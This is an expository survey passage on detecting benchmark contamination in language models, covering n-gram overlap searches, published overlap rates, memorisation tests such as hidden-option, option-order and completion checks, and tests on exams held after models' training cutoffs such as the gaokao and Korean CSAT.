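6. Compare the model's scores on the two groups.

Suppose a nursing exam includes this question: "A nurse must give a patient 600 mg of a drug that comes in 150 mg tablets. How many tablets should the nurse give?" The question has 24 words, so it has 24 − 8 + 1 = 17 eight-word n-grams. Suppose also that the corpus includes a forum page with the question's first sentence, followed by "Answer: 4 tablets". That sentence has 17 words, so 10 of the 17 n-grams match. These cover 17 of the 24 words, or 71%. The search flags the question if the threshold is 50% but not if it is 80%, even though the page gives the answer.

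Developers choose different rules. In *Llama 2* (2023), Meta counted a token as contaminated only if it belonged to a shared run of more than ten tokens. It treated a question as clean if less than 20% of its tokens were contaminated and as contaminated if more than 80% were, so the nursing question would fall in between. *K2-Horizon* describes a search that required a longer overlap for questions by using eight-token n-grams instead of the software's default of five.

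Normalisation also varies. *MixtureVitae* (2025), which describes an open training corpus, includes steps that delete common English words and apply NFKC, the clean-up method that can turn m² into m2. That change would damage a test question, but it helps a search because copies on question-sharing websites often contain it too. The developer needs to alter only the text used for matching.

Scanning a large corpus for every n-gram would take far too long, so large searches use an index. Xu and colleagues' index finds a phrase by working backwards from its last character. To look for "exam", the program finds every "m", keeps those with an "a" before them, then those with an "x" before that, and finally those with an "e" before the "x". The index is 44% of the size of the original text, whereas earlier tools for large corpora needed 2 to 29 times as much space as the text. Xu and colleagues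 indexed 46 terabytes of text in 50 days on one machine, and can now count a phrase's occurrences in it within seconds.

### Missed copies and false matches

An n-gram search can miss a question that has been reworded. Suppose a cram school rewrites the nursing question as "A doctor prescribes 600 mg of a medicine. Each tablet contains 150 mg. How many should the nurse give?" The calculation and the answer are the same, but the two versions share at most four consecutive words, so a search for matching eight-word n-grams finds no overlap.

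*MultiSynt/MT* (2026), which describes a training corpus machine-translated into 36 languages, warns that translation can also hide a benchmark question from a text search. Developers who translate their training data can reduce the problem by searching it before and after translation. In *From Zero to Hero* (2026), Arakelyan, Avetisyan and colleagues did this for a collection of maths and science problems, comparing the English originals with English benchmarks and the Armenian translations with Armenian ones.

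A search for matching 13-word sequences (13-grams) also misses any question with fewer than 13 words. Arakelyan and colleagues used 13-grams, and only 20–53% of the questions in three of their multiple-choice benchmarks were long enough to match. One of the three was INCLUDE, which collects local exam questions in dozens of languages. Even if the search finds no matches for such a benchmark, the shorter questions may still be in the training data.

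The method in *MixtureVitae* can miss questions that an exam body has reused. It discards any n-gram that also occurs in the benchmark's own training split, so if copies of a question ended up in both the training and test splits, the search could not find it.

False matches are common too. Suppose a web page has the nursing question with 900 mg instead of 600 mg, which changes the answer from four tablets to six. The seven n-grams that include the changed number fail to match, but the other ten still cover 71% of the words. Arakelyan and colleagues replace every digit with a zero before matching, which would make the two questions identical. That is reasonable for a developer deleting suspicious documents, since losing a few harmless ones matters little, but it would overstate how much of a benchmark had leaked.

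Law exams are especially prone to false matches because they quote statutes. If a question consists of a 40-word statutory article and 10 words of its own, any page that quotes the article contains 80% of the question. In the Brazilian search, 26 of the 73 matches were legal boilerplate, more than the 23 from republished exams. Stock instructions also cause false matches. "Choose the one option that best completes the sentence" has nine words, enough for two eight-word n-grams, and could appear in thousands of unrelated tests.

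Developers can filter out exam instructions with hand-written patterns, as in *MixtureVitae*, or ignore phrases that are very common in the corpus. The search in *MultiSynt/MT* counts a match as contamination only if the n-gram occurs fewer than ten times. This removes many stock phrases, but it would also miss an exam question that ten websites had copied, which a model is likely to memorise.

### Overlap rates on real exams

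In 2023, OpenAI published rates of overlap between GPT-4's training data and the 34 exams and contests on which it had tested the model. It removed spaces and symbols, drew three 50-character strings at random from each question, and flagged the question if any of the three appeared in the training data. This rule catches many partial copies. If half of a question's possible strings are in the training data, the question has about an 87.5% chance (1 − 0.5³) of being flagged.

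The median rate was 9%, but exams ranged from 0% for the Uniform Bar Exam to 100% for the writing section of the GRE, a graduate admission test. Among the Advanced Placement exams, the rate was 92% for English Literature and 73% for US History, compared with 1% for Biology. The literature and history exams quote published poems, novels and historical documents, so the search may have found those texts rather than the questions about them. OpenAI did not include the answers in its search, so the rates cannot show whether the corpus contained the answers.

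*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports a much higher contamination figure, 98%, for AGIEval, a benchmark of Chinese and American exams. It estimates that contamination raised the scores of Meta's three models by 8.5, 19.9 and 16.3 percentage points, from smallest to largest. Meta searched the training data for eight-token sequences from each question and flagged the question if enough of its tokens fell inside a match. Following a proposal by Singh and colleagues, it set the threshold for each benchmark at the value that gave the largest statistically significant gain across the three models. Meta does not report the thresholds, and the 98% may include questions that appeared only partly in the training data.

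The estimated gains depend on the 2% of questions that Meta considered clean. Its published margins of error imply that it tested about 2,600 AGIEval questions, so the clean group probably had only about 50. The largest model scored 71.6% overall, with an estimated gain of 16.3 points, so its score on the clean questions was about 55%. With 50 questions, the margin of error on that score is roughly 14 points either way, almost as large as the estimated gain. Choosing the threshold that gives the largest gain also tends to exaggerate the gain. Meta could not produce a usable estimate for MMLU because the overlap was too high even at stricter thresholds.

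Xu and colleagues found far less overlap with a stricter rule. They take a 50-character string starting at each word of a question, and call the question "dirty" if at least 80% of these strings appear in the corpus. Their website, the *Benchmark Contamination Monitoring System*, gives the following rates for public corpora, including Common Crawl, a large collection of web pages whose labels give the year and week of each crawl.

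| Corpus | AGIEval | MMLU | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile (text up to 2020) | 0.8% | 13.2% | 0.0% |
| DCLM-baseline (up to 2022) | 3.1% | 28.4% | 0.0% |
| Common Crawl 2025-05 | 2.7% | 13.5% | 10.0% |
| Common Crawl 2025-08 | 3.6% | 9.0% | 3.3% |
| Common Crawl 2025-13 | 3.0% | 12.1% | 6.7% |
| Common Crawl 2025-18 | 7.0% | 11.5% | 40.0% |
| Common Crawl 2025-21 | 9.4% | 11.7% | 40.0% |
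| Common Crawl 2025-26 | 4.6% | 9.2% | 13.3% |

The highest rate for AGIEval is 9.4%, compared with Meta's 98%. The two searches covered different corpora, but much of the gap probably comes from the rules for counting overlap, since a few common eight-token phrases can push a question over a low threshold. An overlap rate is hard to interpret unless the developer states the n-gram length and the threshold.

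The rates also vary between crawls, because each crawl covers different pages. In the last three crawls, the rate for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, was 0.7%, 74.2% and then 7.3%. One or two websites with a copy of the whole benchmark could cause a jump like this. A developer who combines several crawls collects the questions from all of them, so the highest rate in the table is a better guide to the risk than the latest one.

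Xu and colleagues also used a language model to classify the dirty questions across all their benchmarks by what the corpus contained. In the first 2025 crawl, 58% appeared with the correct answer in the benchmark's format, and 6.2% appeared with the answer in other words. Another 30.2% appeared without the answer, and only 3% were false matches under this strict rule.

Searches in smaller languages have found few complete exam questions. Etxaniz, Sainz and colleagues (2024), in *Latxa*, looked for 16,774 questions from practice tests for Basque public-service jobs in the training corpus of their own model. After removing common words, they reported matches at several lengths:

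| Length of the shared run | Questions with a match |
|---|---|
| 6 words | 13.6% |
| 9 words | 7.1% |
| 15 words | 0.1% |

Each row includes only the questions with at least that many words, so the last row covers roughly the longest quarter of the test. Etxaniz and colleagues point out that the questions are full of the names of laws, plans and public offices, which also appear on ordinary web pages. They checked by hand and found no leaked answers. This is fairly good evidence that the corpus contained few of the longer questions in full. But they built Latxa by training Llama 2 further, and they searched only Latxa's corpus, not the text Meta had used to train Llama 2.

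Arakelyan and colleagues searched the Armenian parts of three large public web corpora and found that at most 0.06% of the documents in each matched INCLUDE or the other two hand-built multiple-choice benchmarks. Even this small share of documents could contain a large share of a benchmark's questions. One of the corpora, FineWeb-2, has 1.76 million Armenian documents, so 0.06% would be about 1,000 documents, enough to hold every question in a small benchmark. FineWeb-2 also had 38,800 documents (2.2%) that overlapped with ArmBench, a benchmark that includes translated MMLU-Pro questions. The low rates in *K2-Horizon* are also shares of documents. Developers can use these rates to work out how much text to delete, but interpreting an exam score requires knowing what share of the questions leaked.

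### Why the clean and matched scores are hard to compare

The search itself can create a difference in difficulty between matched and clean questions by picking out certain kinds of question.

Suppose a law exam has 60 questions that quote statutes and 40 that describe new cases, and none of the exam has leaked into a model's training data. The model answers 90% of the statute questions and 60% of the case questions correctly, so it scores 78% overall. The search flags all the statute questions because the quoted text appears online, which leaves only the case questions as clean. The usual calculation subtracts the clean score from the overall score and gives an estimated gain from leakage of 18 points, when the true gain is zero.

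GPT-4 did better on the matched questions in some exams and on the clean ones in others. On the multiple-choice part of AP English Literature, it answered 75.6% of the matched questions correctly and 60.0% of the clean ones, but there were only ten clean questions, so two more correct answers would have raised the second figure to 80%. On the LSAT, it answered 64.1% of the matched questions correctly and 83.6% of the clean ones, so its score rose when OpenAI removed the matched questions.

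A researcher can partly correct for difficulty by testing a second model that could not have seen the exam, such as one trained before the exam took place. If the newer model scores 35 points higher on the matched questions than on the clean ones, and the older model scores 30 points higher, contamination might explain only the 5-point difference. This assumes that the newer model would have improved equally on both groups without contamination. If candidates' results are available for individual questions, as they are for part of KCSAT-ML, the researcher could also compare matched and clean questions that people found equally hard.

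The most direct test is to train two copies of a model, one with the matching documents and one without. *MultiSynt/MT* used a comparison of this kind to verify that removing the flagged documents had no measurable effect on later results. The test avoids unequal difficulty because both copies answer the same questions. But it measures only the effect of the documents that the search found, since any paraphrases the search missed remain in both copies' training data. It is also too expensive to repeat routinely for the largest models.

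### Why outsiders cannot search closed models

Developers of the leading commercial models do not publish their training data, so other researchers cannot search it for exam questions. Many developers who publish their models' parameters also keep the training data private. Anyone can run these models, but the parameters are numbers, not a stored copy of the data.

*Data Contamination Report from the 2024 CONDA Shared Task* (Sainz, García-Ferrero et al., 2024) compiles 566 reports on whether particular corpora and models were contaminated. Most of the searches of private training data it lists came from the developers' own technical reports. Outsiders had searched open corpora or used tests that need only a model's answers.

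A developer's own search is still useful, but outsiders cannot check it, and the developer decides which benchmarks to include. The *Agaram 2.5B* developers cleaned their corpus using a list of benchmarks that left out some on which they later reported scores. Later scans found remaining overlap, and further training did not remove it. Builders of a national exam benchmark face a similar problem, because a developer cannot search for a benchmark that does not yet exist, even if the exam papers have been online for years.

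When a developer's training data is private, researchers can search a public crawl instead. Sainz and colleagues report that contributors found C-Eval, a benchmark of Chinese exam questions, in Common Crawl. Many developers use Common Crawl, so their models may have been trained on these questions, but a particular developer may have removed the relevant pages. Finding no match is also inconclusive, because private training data can include licensed books, users' conversations and synthetic questions that no public crawl contains.

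Another substitute is an ordinary web search. Reddy and Karmakar took nine questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects, 513 in all, and searched for the first 150 characters of each. They flagged 13.8% of the questions because the top five results contained both more than 30% of the question's eight-word n-grams and the exact text of the correct answer. Rates for single subjects are very rough because each is based on nine questions, so the highest, 66.7% in philosophy, represents only six flagged questions.

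The estimate that contamination added about 4 points to the models' accuracy comes from multiplying accuracy by the contamination rate and a fixed 0.4 (0.74 × 0.138 × 0.4 = 0.041). The gain was not measured from the models' answers, and the formula would give the same result if the models had gained nothing. The search shows that a question and its answer are easy to find online, but it cannot show whether a developer collected the page or whether the page existed before the model's training data ended.

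## Detecting memorised questions from a model's answers

Researchers who cannot search a model's training data can look for signs of memorisation in the way it handles exam questions. They might hide part of a question and ask the model to restore it, or check whether the model assigns a higher probability to the published version than to an equivalent one. This evidence is indirect, because exam questions follow conventions and a model can often complete a conventional question it has never seen.

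Some of these tests need only the model's written responses, while others need token probabilities. A language model assigns a probability to each token in a text, given the tokens before it. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole text, but the product is tiny, so researchers usually add the logarithms instead. Anyone can calculate token probabilities for a model with public parameters, but Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024) note in *Benchmarking Benchmark Leakage in Large Language Models* that commercial services typically withhold them. The tests that use probabilities need them for a question the user supplies, and even a service that reports them for the model's own output may not report them for the user's text.

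| Test | What the researcher measures | Token probabilities needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden option | How often the model restores a missing wrong option | No |
| Option order | Whether the published order of the options is the most probable | Yes |
| Dataset order | Whether the published order of the questions is more probable than random orders | Yes |
| Perplexity | How predictable the text is to the model | Yes |
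| Completion | How often the model continues a question word for word | No |
| Altered question | How far accuracy falls when the wording or options change | No |

### Guessing a hidden option

Deng, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Data Contamination in Modern Benchmarks for Large Language Models*, hid one wrong option in each multiple-choice question and asked the model to supply it. They gave the model the question and the other options, and told it which option was correct. They counted how often the model reproduced the hidden option word for word.

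The test assumes that a model would rarely produce the exact words of the hidden option without having seen the question, because the examiner could have chosen many other wrong answers. For example, one MMLU question asked which option was not a non-state actor that threatens the United States. ChatGPT was told that the answer was China, and it restored the hidden option, "Drug traffickers". A model could plausibly guess that from general knowledge, so the researcher has to look at the rate of exact matches over many questions.

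On MMLU, ChatGPT restored 52% of the hidden options and GPT-4 restored 57%, though at least one later paper attributes both figures to GPT-4. Neither model exceeded 12% on any of the other five benchmarks. When Deng and colleagues trained ChatGPT on the MMLU test questions, its rate rose to almost 100%. The method can therefore detect heavy exposure, but this experiment doesn't show how much exposure a rate of 52% implies.

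A low rate is weak evidence that a model has not seen the questions, because a model that does not follow the instructions will fail even if it has memorised them. Llama 2 13B and Mistral 7B restored 0% and 1% of the missing MMLU options, but Deng and colleagues found that most of the open models they tried tended to give the correct answer instead of the missing option, however the instructions were phrased.

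Many exam options are also easy to guess. If options A, B and D are 10 mg, 20 mg and 40 mg, the hidden option C is probably 30 mg. Deng and colleagues removed questions with mathematical symbols, yes-or-no options or options that closely resembled each other. Exam benchmark builders would also need to remove stock options such as "both 1 and 2".

Reddy and Karmakar repeated the test on the MMLU questions from their web search. Five of their six models restored between 13% and 21% of the options exactly. The sixth scored zero, which looks like a fault in reading its responses. Their headline figure, that 72.5% of the questions showed signs of memorisation, is much less convincing because it includes questions where the model only had to fill in one missing word, which it could often work out from the rest of the sentence.

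Questions that no model has seen are a better baseline than random guessing. In *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each restored far fewer options on newly generated questions about machine learning and finance than on three existing benchmarks. This suggests that the models had been exposed to the existing benchmarks, although the new questions may also have had less predictable options.

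### The order of the options

A question with four options can list them in 24 orders (4 × 3 × 2 × 1). In *Training on the Benchmark Is Not All You Need*, Ni, Kong and colleagues (2024) calculate the log probability that a model assigns to the question with its options in each order. They flag the question as leaked if the published order has the highest log probability. Training on a text raises its probability, so a model that has trained on the question should assign the highest probability to the published order.

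A model that had never seen a question and had no preference among the 24 possible orders of its answer options would still rank the published order first 4.2% of the time. On a 1,000-question exam, the test would wrongly flag about 42 questions as memorised.

The 4.2% applies only if the model has no other reason to favour one order, but exam bodies often list numbers and dates in ascending order. If the options are 1912, 1928, 1937 and 1949, a model may give that order the highest probability simply because ascending lists are common in its training data. An option such as "all of the above" also normally comes last.

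To check the test, Ni and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on 500 MMLU questions and then applied the test to those and 500 others. It classified 71% of the 1,000 questions correctly after one pass through the training questions, and 91% after ten. Their precision and recall figures imply that the test flagged 15–20% of the 500 questions they had not trained the model on, far more than 4.2%. The same calculation for Qwen2-7B on CMMLU, a Chinese benchmark, gives about 5%. The MMLU figure may be higher because more of the MMLU questions have a natural order, or because Llama 2 had already seen some of them.

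The test can miss a leak if the benchmark lists the options in a different order from the exam, because a model that learned the question from the exam paper will favour the exam's order. Ni and colleagues suggest that such shuffling could explain why the 35 open models they tested showed only about 4% leakage on CMMLU. To catch shuffled questions, they use a second version of the test that looks for any order whose probability stands out from the rest. This version was no better than guessing after one pass through the training questions, and 80–85% accurate after ten. A natural order can also stand out even if the model hasn't memorised it.

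Comparing models on the same questions helps to rule out natural order as the explanation. On CMB, a benchmark of Chinese medical questions, the basic test flagged 42% of questions for Qwen2-72B. Five options can be arranged in 120 orders, so chance alone would flag less than 1%. The rates for the Qwen models were almost ten times those of other models on the same questions. Model size is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because the small Qwen2-7B was also among the five models with the most signs of leakage. This is fairly strong evidence that the Qwen models had seen many of the questions, though possibly in medical exam papers or on practice websites rather than in CMB itself.

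### The order of the whole dataset

A published benchmark is usually a file with its questions in a fixed order, and a model trained on the file may learn which question follows which. Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, compare the log probability of the whole dataset in its published order with that of randomly shuffled copies. With *m* shuffled copies, the p-value is:

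*p* = (number of shuffled copies more probable than the published order + 1) / (*m* + 1)

If the model assigns a higher probability to two of 99 shuffled copies than to the published order, *p* is (2 + 1) / (99 + 1) = 0.03. A clean dataset would produce a value this low about 3% of the time. The chance that the dataset leaked also depends on how likely a leak was to begin with, so this result does not imply a 97% chance of a leak.

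The p-value cannot fall below 1 / (*m* + 1), so very strong evidence requires a very large number of shuffles. Oren and colleagues therefore also divide the dataset into blocks of neighbouring questions and shuffle each block separately. For each block, they take the log probability of the published order and subtract the average log probability of the shuffled versions. They then use a t-test to check whether the average difference across the blocks is above zero. This version can produce very small p-values with about 50 shuffles per block.

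They tried both versions on a 1.4-billion-parameter model they had trained on Wikipedia text and ten planted test sets of about 1,000 examples each. The tests detected every set that appeared at least ten times in the training data, and sometimes one that appeared only twice. They found little evidence of widespread contamination in four publicly available models.

The p-value is valid only if every order of the questions was equally likely before publication. Exam papers often don't meet this condition because they run from easy to hard, group questions by topic or attach several questions to one passage. A model could therefore assign the published order a higher probability without having seen the paper. Benchmark builders can fix this by shuffling the questions before publishing the file, as Oren and colleagues did with their planted sets.

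A very low p-value from the shuffling test is strong evidence that the benchmark file itself was in the training data. But the test will probably miss a model that learned the same questions from the original papers or a cram school's website, where they appear in a different order. This is a serious gap for exam benchmarks because the papers are often online for years before anyone builds the benchmark.

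Researchers who run the test many times should also expect some false alarms. *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* (2025) applied it to 14 models on four benchmarks and treated any p-value below 0.05 as a sign of contamination. If all 56 combinations had been clean, about three would have fallen below 0.05 by chance. A higher p-value doesn't show that a model is clean either, since the test may have missed a leak.

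### Perplexity and completion

Perplexity measures how predictable a text is to a model. For a text of *t* tokens, it is:

perplexity = exp(−(1/*t*) × sum of the tokens' log probabilities)

If a model assigns every token in a text a probability of 0.5, the text's perplexity is 2, and if it assigns each a probability of 0.1, the perplexity is 10. Training on a text lowers its perplexity. A related measure, Min-K% Prob, averages the log probabilities of only the least probable tokens, because an unseen text is more likely to contain a few very unexpected words.

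No single perplexity threshold separates seen from unseen questions, because perplexity also depends on the model's size, its other training data and the style of the text. A routine question that begins "Which of the following statements is incorrect?" has low perplexity for almost any model. Tests that judge single texts by their probabilities can do little better than guessing on text from models' initial training, where many documents appear only a few times.

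Xu and colleagues compare each benchmark with three versions that ChatGPT reworded. They measure perplexity and run a completion test, which cuts each example at five random points and checks whether the model produces the next few tokens exactly. In one of their examples, a model succeeds at 38.47% of the cut points in the original training questions and 21.52% in the reworded ones, a relative fall of 44%.

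Part of such a fall may come from ChatGPT's writing style. To cancel this out, Xu and colleagues calculate the fall separately for the benchmark's training and test questions, then subtract one from the other. A large difference suggests that one group leaked more. If there is no difference, either both groups leaked equally or neither did. Exam archives usually lack separate training questions, so this correction is often unavailable.

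Completion tests can still reveal particular questions that a model has memorised. In 25 problems from the MATH test set, Qwen-1.8B, a small model, correctly predicted the next five tokens at all five points tested. Exam questions that quote statutes need more caution, because a model that has learned the statute can complete the quotation without having been trained on the exam.

In *LLMEval-Fair*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) show why completion rates need a baseline. They gave models fill-in-the-blank versions of questions from AGIEval, C-Eval and their own private collection of Chinese university exam questions. In tests of 1,000 questions with three attempts each, Claude Sonnet 4 made 224 successful completions on C-Eval, 179 on AGIEval's English questions and also 179 on the private questions. The C-Eval total alone is therefore weak evidence of serious contamination.

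Other models had larger relative gaps. Qwen3-32B made 72 completions on C-Eval and 36 on the private questions. However, o3-mini made 45 on C-Eval and 75 on the private questions, which it was less likely to have seen. Zhang and colleagues conclude that public benchmarks are severely contaminated, which is plausible for some models but too strong a conclusion for the results as a whole. The private questions also came from real exams, so some may have been online elsewhere, and they may have been easier or harder to complete than the public ones.

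A model may complete some questions in a newly held exam from memory if they were reprinted from older papers. Researchers should remove these questions, including any that have been only slightly reworded, before using the exam as a baseline.

### Changing the question

Researchers can look for memorised questions by altering an exam's wording or answer options and checking whether a model's score falls. Xiao and Cheng, for example, compared original and reworded questions. Such a comparison is fair only if both versions are equally hard.

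One common change to a multiple-choice question is to replace the correct option with "none of the others". For a question about which vitamin deficiency causes scurvy, the options would be vitamin A, vitamin D, vitamin K and "none of the others". A model that has only memorised "vitamin C" can no longer choose it. But the question is also harder for a model that has memorised nothing, because it must reject three options instead of recognising one.

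Suppose a model knows the answers to 60% of the questions and guesses the rest, scoring 70% on the original four-option exam. If it never picks "none of the others" when guessing, its score on the altered exam falls to 60%, a ten-point drop unrelated to contamination. Replacing the correct option can also invalidate questions that ask for the best option, such as the first treatment a doctor should try, because one of the remaining treatments may be acceptable.

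Liu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Chinese Large Language Models on Discipline Knowledge Acquisition*, tried several other changes on M3KE, a benchmark of 20,477 questions from Chinese exams. They removed the questions and left only the options, shuffled the options, or had GPT-4 reword the questions. The six small models they tested had the following accuracy in the social sciences:

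| Model | Original | Options only | Options shuffled | Question reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGLM1-6B | 36.5% | 27.9% | 29.8% | 33.1% |
| ChatGLM2-6B | 53.2% | 28.9% | 53.4% | 41.4% |
| ChatGLM3-6B | 57.2% | 28.4% | 55.9% | 39.7% |
| InternLM-7B | 58.6% | 29.4% | 54.6% | 43.9% |
| Baichuan2-7B | 59.9% | 27.8% | 54.1% | 33.5% |
| Qwen-7B | 61.2% | 30.5% | 56.9% | 42.4% |

When shown only the options, every model scored close to the 25% expected from guessing, so the models had not simply memorised which option was correct in each set. Shuffling the options had a modest effect on most models. Rewording had a much larger effect, especially on Baichuan2-7B, which lost 26.4 points.

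Liu and colleagues take the rewording results as a sign that the models do not fully understand the material. Memorised wording or faulty rewriting could also explain the results. They describe no check that GPT-4 preserved the meaning and difficulty of the questions. If GPT-4 dropped a necessary detail, even a model that knew the subject would lose marks. ChatGLM1-6B lost only 3.4 points, but its score was already near the guessing level and had little room to fall.

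They also deliberately trained ChatGLM1-6B on between 20% and 100% of the test questions. Accuracy generally rose with the share of questions the model had seen, but fell at 20% and 80%. Even the best contaminated copy generally scored below ChatGLM2-6B and ChatGLM3-6B, although it beat ChatGLM2-6B at some educational levels. A weak model can evidently train on an entire exam and still score lower than a stronger one, so a high score alone is poor evidence of contamination.

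The later ChatGLM versions also reproduced more of the original questions and options when asked to complete them. These versions came out after M3KE, so their training data may have included it. But more capable models also tend to predict text better, and the developers may have added other exam material.

Rewording can even make questions easier. On about 100 MMLU questions, Reddy and Karmakar found that GPT-4o scored 58.8% on the originals and 67.7% on reworded versions, while Llama 3.3 70B fell from 77.1% to 63.5%. GPT-4o wrote the reworded versions, which may have helped it. With so few questions, some of the difference could also be due to chance.

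A researcher can correct for a difference in difficulty between the two versions, as with matched and clean questions, by testing a second model that could not have seen the exam. The researcher then subtracts its drop in score from the suspected model's. The two models should have similar ability, since a model that already scores near the guessing level cannot drop much further. The researcher could also have people answer both versions to compare their difficulty.

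### How often the tests are wrong

In *Simulating Training Data Leakage in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for LLM Evaluation*, Hidayat, Al Kautsar and colleagues (2025) compared several detectors under controlled conditions. For each model, they chose 600 questions that it had answered incorrectly and that were relatively hard for it to predict, because these were less likely to be in its training data. They then trained the model on 300 of the questions ten times and checked whether the detectors could distinguish those from the other 300.

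The researchers also tried a version of the option-order test that shows the model only two options at a time. It flags a question if the model gives options A and B, in that order, a higher probability than any other ordered pair. This takes far less computation than the full test, because a ten-option question has 90 ordered pairs but more than 3.6 million complete orders. The completion test has the model write each option in turn and flags the question if at least one closely matches the original. The truncated-question test keeps only the last seven words of the question and checks whether the model still answers correctly.

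On MMLU, the four models produced the following ranges. The false-alarm rates follow from the precision and recall that Hidayat and colleagues report.

| Test | Leaked questions detected | Other questions wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Option order | 87–99% | 24–36% |
| Two options at a time | 99–100% | 30–40% |
| Completion | 98–100% | 25–41% |
| Truncated question | 41–71% | 21–37% |

The first three tests caught nearly all the leaked questions but also flagged many that the researchers had not added. Some of these may have been in the models' earlier training data, so the true false-alarm rates could be lower. On HellaSwag, a benchmark of everyday situations with longer and more distinctive options, the completion test detected 92–100% of the leaked questions and raised no false alarms.

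Standard answer options cause some of the errors on MMLU. Its "moral scenarios" questions all use the same combinations of "Wrong" and "Not wrong", which a model can reproduce after seeing similar questions. Professional exams that repeatedly use "True" and "False", or "1 only" and "2 only", would have the same problem. The completion test also requires the correct option, so a model may trigger it simply by answering the question.

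False alarms matter more when few questions have leaked. Suppose 100 questions in a 1,000-question exam leaked, and the completion test detects 98% of them but also flags 41% of the rest. It will flag 98 leaked questions and 369 others, so about 21% of the flagged questions will have leaked. In the experiment, where half the questions had leaked, the same rates meant that about 70% of the flagged questions had leaked.

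The completion test flagged 39.1% of the full MMLU for Qwen2.5-7B, 26.2% for GPT-4o and 3.6% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The first two figures are within the range of false-alarm rates above, so they are not reliable estimates of how much of MMLU these models memorised. Qwen2.5-7B also answered only 64% of its flagged questions correctly. A model may memorise the text of a question without learning the answer.

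Hidayat and colleagues then removed every question that the test had flagged for at least one model that also answered it correctly. These made up about 47% of MMLU. GPT-4o's score fell from 85.1% to 81.7%, and Qwen2.5-7B's from 69.8% to 64.7%. But removing questions that a model answered correctly lowers its score even without contamination. If a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly and a useless test flags 40 at random, about 28 of those 40 will be questions the model answered correctly. Removing them leaves 42 correct answers out of 72, or 58%.

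A fairer method removes all the flagged questions, whether or not the model answered them correctly. When Hidayat and colleagues did this, some models' scores rose, and the only change in the ranking was that GPT-4o narrowly overtook Gemini 2.0 Flash for first place.

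## Testing models on exams held after their training data ends

A post-cutoff test uses an exam first held after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date when its training data ends according to the developer. If the exam did not exist when the developer collected that data, researchers do not need to detect memorised questions. National exams suit this method because examiners write new papers every year and usually keep them secret until exam day. For example, the people who write and review Korea's CSAT spend about 40 days before the exam in isolation, without electronic devices or outside contact.

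A model's score on the new exam is an estimate of how well it answers unseen questions. Researchers can also compare this score with the model's score on older exams. A lower score on the new exam might be a sign of contamination, but the comparison is harder to interpret than the new score alone because exams vary in difficulty from year to year.

### Early comparisons on the gaokao

In 2023, Zhong and colleagues tested GPT-4 on gaokao questions in AGIEval, including some from after its training data ended in September 2021. For each subject, they compared its accuracy on the full set of questions with its accuracy on those from 2022. They left out Chinese, English and history, which had too few questions from 2022.

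The full sets include the 2022 questions, which hides part of any difference. Subtracting them gives GPT-4's accuracy on the older questions alone:

| Subject | Older questions | 2022 questions | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geography | 77.8% of 162 | 73.0% of 37 | 4.8 |
| Biology | 75.0% of 152 | 77.6% of 58 | −2.6 |
| Chemistry | 55.9% of 143 | 42.2% of 64 | 13.8 |
| Physics | 39.0% of 195 | 40.0% of 5 | −1.0 |
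| Mathematics, multiple choice | 49.7% of 304 | 29.8% of 47 | 19.9 |
| Mathematics, fill in the blank | 19.4% of 93 | 4.0% of 25 | 15.4 |

Zhong and colleagues conclude that the drops outside mathematics were minor and that AGIEval remained useful. This is fair for geography and biology, but the chemistry drop is almost as large as the mathematics drops, and five physics questions are too few to show anything. The mathematics drops are probably too large to be chance, but they could reflect harder questions instead of contamination, since Chinese candidates and newspapers widely described the 2022 mathematics papers as unusually hard. The comparison doesn't include human results from each year, which would separate the two explanations.

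*Evaluating the Performance of Large Language Models on GAOKAO Benchmark* (2023) describes a similar design, with a main collection of questions from 2010 to 2022, a separate set from 2023, and a plan to add each June's papers.

### Tests on new papers

*Evaluating Large Language Models on the 2026 Korean CSAT Mathematics Exam* tested 24 models on an exam held on 13 November 2025 (Korea names the exam after the year of university entry). KICE posted the mathematics paper at 14:10, seven people transcribed and checked its 46 questions by hand, and testing began within two hours of the release. The models all came from a list of results on the 2025 AIME and were released before the exam, so none could have been trained on its questions.

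Models in OpenAI's GPT-5 family scored 100 in some versions of the test. Grok 4, Qwen3 235B and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored above 97, and gpt-oss-20B, a small open-weight model, scored 95.7. The scores appear to be simple percentages, so each of the 46 questions is worth 2.2 points and 95.7 means 44 correct answers. The best models were therefore one or two answers apart.

The team gave models that accept images six versions of the test, with the questions as text, as images, or as text with separate figures, and the instructions in Korean or English. Reporting only a model's best score across the versions overstates its performance. A model that gets 97% of such questions right has about a 25% chance of answering all 46 correctly (0.97⁴⁶). Over six independent attempts, its chance of at least one perfect score would be about 82%. The six versions use the same questions, so the attempts are not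 independent and the real increase is smaller.

A model's settings can also affect its score more than whether it saw the exam in training. GPT-5's score rose from 82.6 to 100 when the researchers had it reason more. A comparison between old and new exams is therefore worth little unless the model uses the same settings on both.

A year later, two Korean tests of AI models used the 2027 CSAT, held on 19 November 2026. *It takes only minutes for AI tool to ace all English, math* (Jung, 2026), a Korea Times report, describes a test of three AI tools on all 28 English reading questions and all 46 mathematics questions, without the English listening section.

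| Tool | English reading (28) | Mathematics (46) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 (paid) | 28 | 46 |
| Perplexity (free) | 27 | 44 |
| ChatGPT (free) | 28 | 32 |

Most of the missing marks came from questions left unconfirmed or unanswered. In mathematics, ChatGPT gave two wrong answers and marked another 12 as unconfirmed. Perplexity made one mistake, on a geometry question, and left two questions unanswered because it could not read a chart and a graph in the PDFs. The formulas were garbled for Claude too, but it converted the pages to images and worked from those. It also reported running code to check two probability questions.

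Jung notes that this was not a controlled ranking, since settings and tool use differed. The test measures what a user could get from each product the day after the exam, including whether it could open a file. It is a less reliable measure of what the models could work out unaided, especially since an answer key was already public and the report does not rule out web searches.

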